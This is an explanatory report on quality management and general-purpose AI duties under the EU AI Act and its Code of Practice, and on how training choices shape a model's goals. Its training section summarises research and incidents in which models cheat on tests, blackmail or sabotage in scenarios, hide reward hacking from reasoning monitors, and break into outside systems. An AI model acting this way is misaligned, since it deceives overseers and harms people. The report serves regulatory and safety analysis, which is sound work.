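# Quality management duties in the EU AI Act and the Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, and how far they reach into training

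## What do the AI Act and the Code of Practice require, and of whom?

The EU AI Act, formally Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force on 1 August 2024 and applies in stages, the last of which begins in August 2028. The Act prohibits a short list of practices, such as certain forms of social scoring and most emotion recognition at work, and requires chatbot providers to let people know they are dealing with a machine. It places no requirements on most AI systems. The European Commission's *Frequently Asked Questions* cites an estimate from the time of the original proposal that put their share at 85%.

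Two sets of rules in the Act go much further. One applies to high-risk AI systems, which are either used for purposes the Act lists as sensitive, such as recruitment, or built into regulated products. The other applies to general-purpose AI models, which can do a wide range of tasks and which other companies can build into their software. Both concern how a developer makes its product as well as the product itself. They therefore raise the question of how far EU law reaches into training, when a model learns from data and rewards and acquires the tendencies that steer its behaviour.

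### Two separate sets of duties

The high-risk duties apply to AI systems, while the general-purpose duties apply to AI models. A model becomes part of a system only when someone adds other components, such as a user interface, as the European Commission explains. For example, a large language model is typically a general-purpose model. If a software firm builds a CV-screening tool on top of it, that tool is a high-risk system, and the high-risk duties fall primarily on the firm that sells it.

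An AI system can count as high-risk in two ways. It may have a use listed in Annex III of the Act, which covers eight areas where AI is particularly sensitive. Examples in the European Commission's *AI Act* overview include software that sorts CVs, scores exams or decides who can get a loan. Or it may be a safety component of a product regulated under the EU laws listed in Annex I (the Commission's example is robot-assisted surgery), or be such a product itself. An Annex III system is not high-risk if it poses no significant risk of harm, but a provider who relies on this exemption must document its reasoning before release and register the system.

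Providers of high-risk systems must manage risks, keep logs, make human oversight possible, supply instructions for use and register the system in an EU database. Their duties under Articles 10 and 17 relate most directly to training. Article 10 sets quality criteria for the data sets on which a provider trains, validates and tests a system. Article 17 requires a quality management system, meaning the written policies, procedures and responsibilities an organisation uses to control how it makes a product.

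Chapter V of the Act sets two tiers of duties for providers of general-purpose models. Article 53 requires every provider to document its model, give information to the companies that build on it, adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law and publish a summary of the content used in training. Article 55 adds duties for providers of models with systemic risk, the Act's term for large-scale risk specific to the most capable general-purpose models. According to the European Commission's questions and answers on general-purpose models, these providers must assess and mitigate that risk, including by running model evaluations, and must report serious incidents and ensure adequate cybersecurity.

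A model belongs to the upper tier if it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Because capability is hard to measure in law, the Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities once the cumulative computation used to train it exceeds 10^25 floating-point operations (elementary arithmetic steps). The Commission can change this threshold. Under Article 51, reproduced in the law firm Hannes Snellman's *CHAPTER V*, it can also classify a model below the threshold as having systemic risk, either on its own initiative or after an alert from the Act's scientific panel.

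Under Article 52, also in Hannes Snellman's compilation, the provider itself must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the condition or learning that it will meet it. A provider can learn this well before a training run ends, because it plans its computing budget in advance. It may contest the presumption, but it must then demonstrate from the model's capabilities that the model presents no systemic risk despite the computation spent on it, as Technology's Legal Edge noted in *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025). On that wording, evidence about how a model tends to behave would presumably not be enough, because a model is placed in the upper tier for its capabilities, regardless of its goals.

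### Four legal terms

A *provider* is whoever develops an AI system or a general-purpose AI model, or has one developed, and places it on the EU market under its own name or trademark, whether or not customers pay. The duties apply wherever the provider is established, so a Californian company that offers a model in the EU has the same duties as a Parisian one. These provisions are in Articles 2 and 3 of the Act, which the law firm Osborne Clarke reproduces in its marked-up text of the current law, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

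*Placing on the market* means first making a system or model available in the EU in the course of a commercial activity. Most duties in the Act depend on this event. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ* on its guidelines for general-purpose AI, a model is placed on the market when people in the EU can first use it through a programming interface, a download, a cloud service or an application that contains it. Purely internal use also counts if the company relies on the model for processes essential to a product or service it provides to others, or if the use affects the rights of people in the EU.

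*Conformity assessment* is the process of demonstrating whether a high-risk system meets the requirements of Chapter III, Section 2 of the Act, including Article 10. The provider often does this itself. Of the uses in Annex III, only biometric systems, such as remote facial recognition, can currently involve an outside assessment body, according to recital 43 of the EU's July 2026 amending regulation. For AI in regulated products, the provider follows the procedure in the relevant product law. General-purpose models do not go through conformity assessment, because the definition covers only high-risk systems.

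A *harmonised standard* is a technical standard that the European standardisation organisations draw up at the Commission's request. Once it is cited in the EU's Official Journal, a provider who follows it has a presumption of conformity, meaning that authorities start by assuming the provider has met the requirements the standard covers. This protection is valuable to a company facing broadly worded duties, and the Code of Practice does not offer it.

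### What the Code of Practice is

Articles 53 and 55 leave open what a provider must do to "assess and mitigate" a systemic risk. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published on 10 July 2025, fills in the detail. Its Transparency and Copyright chapters address Article 53 and are meant for all providers of general-purpose models. Its third chapter, Safety and Security, addresses Article 55 and concerns only the few providers whose models carry systemic risk, according to the European Commission's official page for the Code, *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. This chapter contains nearly everything in the Code that bears on a model's tendencies.

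Thirteen independent experts appointed by the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose AI models, wrote the Code. The process began in July 2024 and involved more than 1,400 participants from industry, academia, civil society, rightsholders and national governments. According to the Commission's questions and answers on the Code, the experts held three rounds of consultation and received over 1,600 written submissions. The Commission and the AI Board, which is made up of member state representatives, then confirmed that the Code is an adequate tool for demonstrating compliance.

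The Code is voluntary and imposes no obligations of its own, so a fine would have to rest on a breach of the Act. Following the Code also does not settle whether a provider has obeyed the Act. The objectives of the Safety and Security chapter state that adherence "does not constitute conclusive evidence of compliance" with Articles 53 and 55. Recital 41 of the July 2026 amending regulation likewise describes codes of practice as having "limited legal effect" and notes that they grant no presumption of conformity. The regulation also removed the Commission's power to approve such a code by implementing act, a form of binding legal decision. Under the new Article 56(6), the Commission assesses whether a code is adequate and publishes its assessment.

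Signatories mostly gain a simpler relationship with the regulator. The European Commission focuses its enforcement on whether they adhere to the Code, according to its *General FAQ* on signing. A provider that doesn't sign must show compliance by other adequate means and report its measures to the AI Office. It should also explain why those measures suffice, for instance through a gap analysis that compares them with the Code's. It can expect more requests for information and for access to its models. The Code therefore has some influence even on companies that rejected it, because the AI Office can use it as a benchmark and invites them to compare their measures with it. The extent of that influence is unclear, since these companies can argue that a different measure is adequate.

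Companies can sign the Code or withdraw from it at any time. They can also opt out of single chapters, but then they lose the Code's benefits for the duties those chapters cover. The AI Office reviews the Code at least every two years, and an updated text covers signatories only if they sign again.

### Who has signed

The first list of signatories had about 26 companies on 1 August 2025 (Kroet, 2025). In September 2026 the European Commission's list had 21 full signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft and OpenAI from the United States, and Mistral AI and Aleph Alpha from Europe. xAI has signed only the Safety and Security chapter and must show by other means that it meets the transparency and copyright duties.

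Meta had declined to sign the Code as of January 2026, according to the Wikipedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, which also names Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek as major Chinese developers that had not signed. If these companies place general-purpose models on the EU market, they have the same duties under the Act as the signatories.

Most providers of the most advanced models have signed the Code and are implementing it, according to the European Commission in *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*. This is a better indication of the Code's importance for safety than the number of signatories, because many signatories are small or specialised firms. A company with no systemic-risk model and no plans for one has nothing to do under the Safety and Security chapter unless it volunteers a model for it.

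### The timetable after the AI Omnibus

Under the original Act, most of the high-risk duties would have applied from 2 August 2026. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI or AI Omnibus, amended the Act with effect from 27 July 2026. It postponed the high-risk duties but did not change the starting date of the general-purpose duties. The EU explained in recital 40 of the Omnibus that standards, guidance and the setting up of national supervisory authorities were all late, so keeping the original date would have raised compliance costs without justification.

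The table below follows the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*. It adds the dates for older models and systems from the Commission's answers on the Code and from the amended Article 111.

| Date | What happens | Who is affected |
|---|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Definitions and first prohibitions apply | All providers and users within the Act's scope |
| 2 August 2025 | General-purpose duties apply (Articles 53 and 55) | Providers of general-purpose AI models |
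| 27 July 2026 | The AI Omnibus enters into force | Mainly providers of high-risk AI systems |
| 2 August 2026 | The Commission can enforce the general-purpose duties, including with fines | Providers of general-purpose AI models |
| 2 August 2027 | General-purpose duties extend to models placed on the market before 2 August 2025 | Providers of older general-purpose AI models |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties apply to the sensitive uses in Annex III, including Articles 10 and 17 | Providers of, for example, recruitment or credit-scoring systems |
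| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties apply to AI in products under Annex I, including Articles 10 and 17 | Providers of, for example, AI in medical devices |
| 2 August 2030 | High-risk duties extend to older systems intended for public authorities | Providers and public-sector users of those systems |

As of December 2026, Articles 10 and 17 do not yet apply to anyone, while the general-purpose duties have applied for sixteen months. For the first twelve months, the Commission could not impose fines. The AI Office used the time for what it calls technical compliance dialogues with providers, and it promised signatories that it would treat incomplete implementation as good faith. That leniency ended on 2 August 2026. The provisions that now bear on a developer's training decisions are Articles 53 and 55 and, if it has signed, those of the Code.

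The AI Omnibus also removed machinery from the products to which the high-risk duties in Articles 10 and 17 apply directly. The Commission must instead write corresponding requirements into the EU's machinery law, to apply by 2 August 2028. For other regulated products, the Commission must specify by August 2027 where existing product law already protects people equally well. That law can then apply instead of parts of the Act, potentially including Articles 10 and 17.

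Under the amended Article 111, a high-risk system that reached the market before the rules began to apply to it is exempt unless its design changes significantly afterwards. The exemption also covers later units of the same type and model, provided at least one unit was sold in time. A recruitment tool that goes on sale in November 2027 could therefore remain on sale for years without its provider having to satisfy Article 10 or Article 17. Article 111 and the recital that explains it leave open whether retraining the model inside such a tool counts as a significant design change. Providers of general-purpose models have no comparable exemption, only a later deadline for models that predate August 2025.

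## Which training decisions shape a model's goals?

Developers usually train a large language model in stages. In *pretraining*, which uses most of the data and computing power, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a vast amount of text. Each error slightly changes the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output. The resulting base model can continue almost any text, but it does not reliably answer questions or follow instructions.

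*Fine-tuning* continues training on a much smaller set of examples, such as conversations in which an assistant gives good answers, and the model learns to produce similar ones. In *reinforcement learning*, the model makes its own attempts at a task and a grader scores them. The grader can be a person, another model or a program that tests code. The training procedure then makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Developers use reinforcement learning to train agents, which carry out tasks with software tools, and reasoning models, which write out a *chain of thought* before they answer.

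Every stage of training has an objective, a quantity to increase or reduce, such as reward or prediction error. The model acquires tendencies that scored well on this objective, rather than receiving it as an instruction, and they steer its behaviour in situations the training never covered. These tendencies are the model's goals in the sense used here. They can differ from the objective, which can itself differ from what the developer wanted. *Desired behaviors*, an article on ethics in machine learning, traces alignment problems to one such mismatch, between predicting the next token on a web page and following a user's instructions helpfully and safely.

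Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) define two common failures in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*. In *reward hacking*, a model exploits loopholes to score well in training. In *goal misgeneralisation*, it learns a goal that improves its training score but differs from what people intended. Either can lead to sycophancy, where a model endorses a user's mistaken beliefs instead of correcting them.

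Nobody can yet read a model's goals from its parameters. Researchers mostly infer them from behaviour in invented scenarios, and a model may behave differently if it detects that it is being tested. This limits the evidence, but there is evidence that six training decisions affect these goals: the choice of pretraining data; the written specification of intended behaviour and the examples used to teach it; the reward signal and graders; the tasks and environments; whether to reward or penalise the model's written reasoning; and whether to continue, roll back or retrain when bad behaviour appears during training.

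### Pretraining data

A developer decides which text to collect, what to filter out and what to add. Some of the text is about AI, including science fiction and research papers on deceptive machines, and a model could learn from it how an AI typically behaves.

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, tested this with four models of 6.9 billion parameters. One was trained on ordinary web data, and another on web data with most text about AI removed. The other two were trained on ordinary data plus synthetic documents, about 1% of the total, in which AI systems behaved badly (for one model) or well (for the other) in high-stakes situations. The researchers then gave each model thousands of short scenarios with two possible actions, one of them misaligned, such as deceiving its developers or avoiding shutdown. The table shows how often each base model chose the misaligned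 action.

| Pretraining data | Scenarios that the synthetic documents covered | Scenarios that they did not cover |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web data | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

Adding good examples worked much better than filtering, and the benefit extended to scenarios the team's documents didn't cover and persisted after fine-tuning. When prompted to be helpful, honest and harmless, the fine-tuned model with good examples chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model with ordinary data. Bad examples had a less predictable effect. After the same fine-tuning, the model trained on them behaved better than the one with ordinary data, possibly because the later training could target bad behaviour more easily once the model had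 learned to represent it. A rule that only banned such text from training data might therefore do little good.

A developer can also make this decision late. When Tice and colleagues added the good examples only in the last 1% of the base model's training, the fine-tuned model chose the misaligned action 15.2% of the time, compared with 13.2% when they spread the examples throughout.

These are small models, well behind the frontier, and the team did not train them with reinforcement learning. Choosing between two written options is also weaker evidence of a goal than an agent's behavior over a long task. But *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) reports related evidence from a more capable model, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4. The researchers tested it in fictional dilemmas where an AI agent could, for example, sabotage research. It misbehaved more often when the AI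 in the scenario had a name other than Claude. They suspect that when safety training does not cover a situation, a model falls back on what it learned about AI in pretraining.

### The written specification and the examples

Some developers write down how their models should behave, as Anthropic does in what it calls Claude's constitution. To influence a model's goals, the developer has to turn such a specification into training material, and Kutasov and colleagues found that how it does this makes a large difference.

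Researchers first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples of an AI declining to do something unethical that would have advanced its assigned goal. The examples closely resembled the tests, in which the model could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame a person for a crime. Yet the average rate of misbehaviour fell only from 22% to 15%. When the AI in the examples also reasoned about its ethics and values, the rate fell to about 3%.

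In another set of examples, which looked quite different from the tests, a user faced an ethical dilemma and the AI gave advice in line with the constitution. This set achieved the same improvement as the best version of the test-like examples with about one twenty-eighth of the text, and the resulting model also did better on a broader assessment of its behaviour. In a separate experiment, training on documents about the constitution and stories about well-behaved AI reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. Improvements from training on such documents persisted through later reinforcement learning.

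These experiments also show that a good test result can mislead. Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on scenarios similar to the blackmail test, and its blackmail rate reached near zero. In situations far from that training, the model still misbehaved much more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5, a difference that a regulator could not have seen from the blackmail score alone.

Examples can also change a model's goals by accident. Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks in which every answer contained an undisclosed security flaw. When they then asked the model questions unrelated to code, about 20% of its answers were misaligned, including claims that AI should enslave humans. The original model gave no such answers. With the more capable GPT-4.1, the rate was about 50%. The researchers call this *emergent misalignment*, which they first described in February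 2025.

Fine-tuning on insecure code did not make the model broadly misaligned when the user in the examples explicitly asked for such code, for instance for teaching. Betley and colleagues therefore suspect that the apparent intent behind the examples matters, as well as the code itself. Other groups have since produced emergent misalignment with bad medical advice, risky financial advice and other narrow data sets.

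Most of these data sets are at least partly artificial, and a developer would rarely train a model on nothing but flawed code. Betley and colleagues describe the resulting behaviour as diffuse and not directed at any goal, so it counts as a change of goals only in the broad sense of tendencies that carry over between situations. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* that a model's internal activations before fine-tuning could partly predict how it would score on particular questions afterwards. The same examples may therefore affect different models differently.

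Developers also cannot always spot harmful training examples by reading them. In *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, researchers made GPT-4.1 misaligned by training it on insecure code, then had it generate number sequences. They removed every sequence containing a number with negative associations, such as 666. Training another model on the remaining sequences could still make it misaligned.

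### The reward signal and graders

A grader can only approximate what a developer wants. *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (Baker, Huizinga and colleagues) compares the problem to a 1902 scheme in Hanoi, where the city paid residents for each rat tail they handed in and some people began to farm rats.

The researchers found similar behaviour in 2025 while OpenAI was training what was then its most advanced model. The model had to add features to software so that all the automated tests passed. It found one way to end the program before all the tests had run and another way to skip them. Because both tricks earned reward, training reinforced them until they affected nearly every coding environment in the run.

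*Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, a study by MacDiarmid and colleagues that Anthropic published in November 2025, found that models which learned to cheat in the company's own coding environments also became misaligned on unrelated tests. This is important evidence because Anthropic used environments from its real training. However, outsiders cannot repeat the experiment exactly because they lack access to those environments and to Claude's parameters.

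At the UK AI Security Institute, Golechha, Black and Bloom tried to reproduce the result with four openly available models (*(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, 2026). They trained the models on programming problems with three deliberate loopholes. In one version, they described the loopholes in the prompt and told the models not to use them. All four models still learned to cheat under most settings. In another version, the models had first read about the loopholes in synthetic documents, and only two of the four learned to cheat.

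The wider effects were inconsistent. One 7-billion-parameter model framed a colleague in 65% of runs of one test, but its average across six misalignment tests was 12.8%. That average is hard to attribute to cheating, because a comparison model also became more misaligned after the same training without loopholes. When the researchers combined the documents with the prompts, three models became more misaligned and the largest became less so. Learning to cheat can evidently affect a model's behaviour in other tasks, but a developer cannot assume that it will or predict how large the effect will be.

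Reward hacking was still widespread in 2026. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), a review by the non-profit research institute MIRI, reports that agents often wrote the expected answers into their code or tampered with the tests, sometimes despite instructions not to. The latest models may be better. *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) covers a report that OpenAI's and Anthropic's newest models are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks.

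### The tasks and environments

A training environment is the setting in which a model attempts a task, including the instructions, files and tools. Mistakes in the environment can reward cheating even if the developer has a sensible idea of what should earn a high score. In some of OpenAI's coding environments, for example, staff had not removed compiled files that contained the reference solution. Baker and colleagues found that the model decompiled these files to get the answer.

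A model's behaviour can also depend on what its training environments leave out. When Anthropic trained its Claude 4 models, nearly all of the environments meant to teach harmless behaviour were conversations without tools. Kutasov and colleagues now think that gaps like this largely explain why those models sometimes resorted to blackmail when acting as agents. To test whether variety helps, they took conversations containing harmful requests and added more varied background instructions and descriptions of tools. Although the model never needed the tools, its behaviour in the blackmail, sabotage and framing tests improved somewhat faster than with the original conversations alone.

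Real incidents provide further evidence. In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of four cases in which Claude models broke into outside computer systems during cybersecurity tests. The models were told they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. It repeatedly described its surroundings as a simulation, despite considerable evidence that they were real. Anthropic calls this *biased reasoning*, because the model interpreted the evidence in ways that justified continuing its task.

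In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 case, that model took a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of runs, compared with roughly 30% for two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. Anthropic suspects that changes to its training environments explain some of the improvement, and it found in an experiment that adding more environments designed to teach aligned behaviour reduced biased reasoning. Even with full access to its own records, the company could not find a single root cause for the original problem or trace it to a particular training decision. Biased reasoning appeared in transcripts from reinforcement learning but did not become more frequent as training went on.

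### Rewarding or penalising written reasoning

A model's chain of thought can reveal that the model is about to cheat. During the OpenAI run, Baker and colleagues used the weaker GPT-4o to look for the two widespread tricks. It detected 95% of cases with access to the chain of thought, but 60% when it saw only the model's actions and final output.

Developers could use such a monitor in training to penalise reasoning that mentions cheating. Baker and colleagues tried this with a less advanced model in coding environments where cheating was deliberately easy. A small amount of this training produced a more capable model that cheated no more than before. With more training, the model learned to write innocent-looking reasoning while still cheating at a significant rate.

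Google did something similar by accident in a training run where a penalty for taking shortcuts also applied to the model's written reasoning (Dragan and Popa, 2026, *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*). Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). During the run, signs of reward hacking in the model's solutions rose by 26%, while hacking-related terms became 61% less frequent in its reasoning. The share of hacks that the reasoning did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run where the reasoning was hidden from the grader, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the penalty caused the decline.

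The Google run was small and did not produce a released model, but it agrees with OpenAI's experiment. Both suggest that penalising a model's reasoning can hide a bad tendency without removing it. Google cites this as an example of why it does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning. However, avoiding such penalties does not guarantee candid reasoning. In experiments by Golechha and colleagues, one model more often cheated without mentioning it when a training setting kept it closer to its starting point, even though that setting did not target its reasoning.

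### Continuing, rolling back or retraining

Developers regularly save copies of a model, called checkpoints, during training. If bad behaviour appears, they can fix the apparent cause and continue, return to an earlier checkpoint, or repeat a whole stage. The public evidence on this decision is weaker because it comes largely from single runs in which nobody compared the options.

OpenAI fixed the bugs behind the two widespread tricks and continued training, and the rate of each trick dropped quickly. Baker and colleagues warn that this may be less reassuring than it looks, because if a developer repairs only the loopholes its monitor can find, training might push the model towards ones the monitor misses. They had not seen evidence of this but could not rule it out.

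Developers who return to an earlier checkpoint must decide how far back to go. Betley and colleagues trained an open coding model on insecure code and examined checkpoints every ten steps. The model's coding began to change before their tests could detect broader misalignment, at around step 40. Bad behaviour on the training task might therefore serve as an early warning, but the two changes were not clearly separate enough for the researchers to recommend stopping early as a simple remedy. Further training can also help. Betley and colleagues cite another group's finding that a small number of harmless examples notably reduced emergent misalignment, even when the examples came from a different subject area.

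### Four degrees of legal reach

Suppose a developer that has signed the Code is training a general-purpose model large enough to fall under the Act's systemic-risk duties, and plans to release it in the EU in a few months. Halfway through reinforcement learning, a monitor flags the model for cheating on its coding tasks. For several days, the model has earned reward by making the tests pass without solving the problems.

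The developer could repair the tests and continue, which takes little effort but keeps whatever the model has already learned. It could go back to a checkpoint from before the cheating began and lose several days of work, or restart reinforcement learning. It could also penalise any reasoning that mentions cheating, but the monitor would then report fewer cases whether or not the model had stopped.

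This report uses its own four-level scale for how much a legal duty could affect this choice. The scale does not appear in the Act or the Code.

- **Record:** the developer must document what it found and what it decided to do.
- **Test:** it must check how the model behaves as a result, for instance whether the cheating has spread to other tasks.
- **Justify:** it must give reasons for its choice, such as why repairing the tests was enough.
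- **Limit:** it may not choose certain options, such as penalising the reasoning or continuing the run before it has dealt with the problem.

A duty can involve one of these degrees without the others. If the law required only a test of the finished model, the developer could continue the run, pass the test and never have to tell anyone about the cheating.

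## What must a quality management system under Article 17 contain?

Article 17 comes closer than any other high-risk rule to regulating a developer's day-to-day work. It requires providers to have written procedures for designing, building, testing and monitoring their systems, but it sets few requirements for how good the results must be. Those requirements come mainly from Articles 9 and 15 and Annex IV, so Article 17's influence on a training decision, such as the choice of reward, depends largely on them.

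### A controlled process as evidence of a sound product

Quality management developed in manufacturing. Its best-known standard, ISO 9001, dates from 1987 and can apply to any kind of organisation. In its guide to Article 17, Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA (2025), describes a quality management system as a set of processes that help an organisation keep improving its performance. The premise is that a company will consistently make sound products if it decides in advance how to do its work, checks that staff follow the plan and corrects what goes wrong.

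This approach is most useful when inspecting the finished product cannot show whether it is safe. A syringe manufacturer shows that its sterilisation process works and then monitors the process, because opening every package to test for sterility would ruin the syringes. EU law requires medical-device manufacturers to run a quality management system, and they commonly follow ISO 13485, a standard written for their industry.

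AI developers have a similar problem, because tests cover only a fraction of the situations a system will meet. But engineers know what temperature kills bacteria and how long to maintain it, while developers have no comparable knowledge of which training process produces which tendencies. Even Anthropic could not trace its models' biased reasoning to a particular training decision. A provider can therefore follow its procedures exactly and still not know what its model has learned.

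### The thirteen elements

Article 17(1) lists thirteen elements that every quality management system must include. The table groups them by function, following the amended text in the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 17*.

| Function | Points | What the provider must set out |
|---|---|---|
| Complying with the law | (a), (e), (j) | A compliance strategy, including how it handles conformity assessment and changes to the system; the technical specifications it applies; how it communicates with authorities, customers and others |
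| Making the system | (b), (c), (d), (f) | Procedures for design, development, testing and data management |
| Managing risk | (g), (h), (i) | A risk management system; monitoring after release; reporting of serious incidents |
| Running the organisation | (k), (l), (m) | Record-keeping; resources, including security of supply; who is responsible for each element |

Point (m) matters for training because it requires the provider to decide who is responsible for each part of the work. AESIA suggests, for example, that a member of the design team take responsibility for design procedures. It also recommends that different people build and test a system. In a small company, one person may hold several of these roles.

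### Design, development and testing

Point (b) requires procedures for design, design control and design verification, but the Act does not define these terms. In quality management, *design control* means setting requirements before the work starts, reviewing the design against them and approving any changes. *Design verification* means checking that the design meets those requirements.

AESIA's guide recommends that providers derive the system's design from the measures needed against identified risks, as well as from technical requirements. It also says they should verify that the objective function (the training objective) suits the system's purpose and risks. A provider that followed this advice would have to examine its reward before using it. However, the guide is not legally binding, and Article 17 does not mention objective functions.

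Point (c) covers development, quality control and quality assurance. Quality control means finding faults in the work itself, while quality assurance means making sure the process avoids them. For accuracy, AESIA recommends automated tests at every stage of development to check that the model's results stay within the ranges set in the design. Developers should also compare the model with simpler baseline models and keep evidence of every check. These tests would show whether a fine-tuning run had damaged something the provider chose to measure, but they could miss changes in the model's other tendencies.

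Under point (d), the provider must test the system before, during and after development, but decides how often. AESIA recommends recording the versions of the data and the model, the expected and actual results, and the seriousness of any failure. After a fix, the new record should refer to the failed test and describe the solution.

Suppose the provider of a high-risk system discovers during reinforcement learning that its model has been cheating. An auditor could later see from records like these that the provider had repaired the faulty tests and continued the run. But the provider would log the cheating as a failure only if its test plan treated it as one, and point (d) would not require it to return to an earlier checkpoint.

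*Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two ways of verifying compliance. *Controls* are organisational safeguards, such as documentation and quality procedures, that establish accountability. *Tests* provide empirical evidence of how a system behaves. Most of the thirteen elements are controls, so an auditor could find all of these controls in good order and still know little about the model's behaviour.

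### What the procedures have to achieve

Points (e) and (g) of the list connect these procedures to requirements for the AI system itself. Under point (e), the provider must name the technical specifications and standards it applies. If harmonised standards do not cover all the requirements in Chapter III, Section 2 of the Act, the provider must explain how it will meet the rest. That section includes Article 9 on risk management and Article 15 on accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Point (g) makes the risk management system described in Article 9 part of the quality management system.

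Article 9 requires the provider to identify known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. It must consider both the system's intended purpose and foreseeable misuse. Article 9(5) then sets an order for dealing with the risks:

1. Eliminate or reduce them through design and development, as far as technically feasible.
2. Where appropriate, add measures to control the risks that remain.
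3. Give the companies that use the system the information they need and, where appropriate, training.

Any remaining risk must be acceptable. This is the strongest constraint on training among the provisions connected to Article 17, because a provider can't just put a warning in the manual if a feasible design change would reduce the risk. Choosing a reward is part of development, so the provider may have to change the reward.

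Article 9 concerns harm to people's health, safety and rights, so an undesirable tendency is covered only if it could lead to such harm. The article is also limited to risks that the provider can reasonably reduce through design, development or technical information. Providers must test their systems against metrics and thresholds set in advance, but they choose these themselves.

Article 15 requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy. *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?* (Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues, 2026) explains that accuracy here means how well a system performs its intended task, rather than the statistic of the same name. The Act sets no metric or threshold. The paper illustrates why the choice of metric matters with a skin-cancer app advertised as 99.8% accurate. Melanoma is so rare in the general population that an app that always answered "no melanoma" could score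 about as well.

Harmonised standards are unlikely to settle such questions. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues expect them to describe procedures and leave the difficult value judgements to providers and, eventually, the authorities.

Article 15 also requires a system to perform consistently throughout its life in accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. A regulator could argue that a model breaches this requirement if it performs well in these respects when it detects a test and worse in real use, but the regulator would need evidence from real use.

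Annex IV lists what the provider must put in the *technical documentation*, the file it uses to show that a system complies. Several items concern training directly. The provider must describe its development methods, including any pre-trained model it used and how it modified that model. It must also explain its key design choices, the reasons and assumptions behind them, and what the system is "designed to optimise for". It must justify its performance metrics and keep signed and dated test reports.

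Annex IV mainly requires the provider to record and justify its decisions, rather than test or limit them. It does not prohibit any particular objective. A provider could also describe its reward accurately and completely without knowing that the model had learned to earn it in an unintended way.

### Small firms, regulated products and banks

Article 17(2) requires the quality management system to be proportionate to the size of the provider's organisation. The AI Omnibus added a specific mention of small and medium-sized enterprises and small mid-caps, which are companies that have just outgrown that size. A start-up can therefore have shorter procedures and fewer specialised roles than a multinational, but it must still apply the rigour needed to make its AI system comply. For example, Article 9 requires both a ten-person company and a large one selling the same kind of recruitment tool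 to reduce the risk of discrimination.

Under Article 17(3), companies in regulated industries that already have a quality management system under EU law, such as medical-device manufacturers, can add the thirteen elements to it instead of building a second system.

Banks and other financial institutions are partly exempt. If EU financial law already regulates their internal governance, following those rules counts as having a quality management system, but they must still comply with points (g), (h) and (i), on risk management, monitoring after release and serious incidents. When a bank develops its own credit-scoring model, design control therefore falls under financial governance rules rather than point (b). Articles 9 and 15 and Annex IV still apply to the system it builds with that model.

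### Who checks the system

Providers of recruitment tools and most other Annex III systems assess their own compliance through *internal control*, the procedure in Annex VI. The provider verifies that its quality management system meets Article 17, that the technical documentation shows the system meets the requirements that apply to it, and that the design and development process matches the documentation. No outside body has to see the documentation before the system goes on sale.

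For some systems, including certain biometric ones, the outside assessor is a *notified body*, which a member state has designated for this work. *The first draft AI Act standard for public consultation*, by the law firm CMS, explains that these bodies assess the quality management system against Article 17 and evaluate proposed changes to it. Under Annex VII, a notified body can also get access to the trained model and its parameters, but only if other reasonable means of checking compliance have proved insufficient.

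National authorities can examine any high-risk system after release, demand its documentation, and fine the provider up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover for breaching its duties. This gives providers a reason to keep honest records, but an authority would usually examine a training decision long after the provider made it.

### The new European standard, EN 18286

Article 17 lists the procedures a provider must have but doesn't specify how to write them. The European standard EN 18286 is meant to provide that detail. In May 2023, the Commission asked two European standards organisations, CEN and CENELEC, for standards on high-risk AI. They missed deadlines in April and August 2025, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act – Implementation timeline* (Marcelin, 2026).

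CEN and CENELEC adopted EN 18286 on 12 July 2026, according to the regulatory database Digital Policy Alert. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) describes the standard as a clearer route to showing compliance with Article 17. The standard applies across sectors.

The Commission has since cited the standard in the EU's Official Journal, through Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2274. Digital Policy Alert dates its status as a harmonised standard from 14 October 2026. A provider who follows the standard now has a presumption of conformity, though an authority can still challenge this with evidence. In October 2026 it was the only harmonised standard for the Act, and standards on risk management, data and accuracy were still in development.

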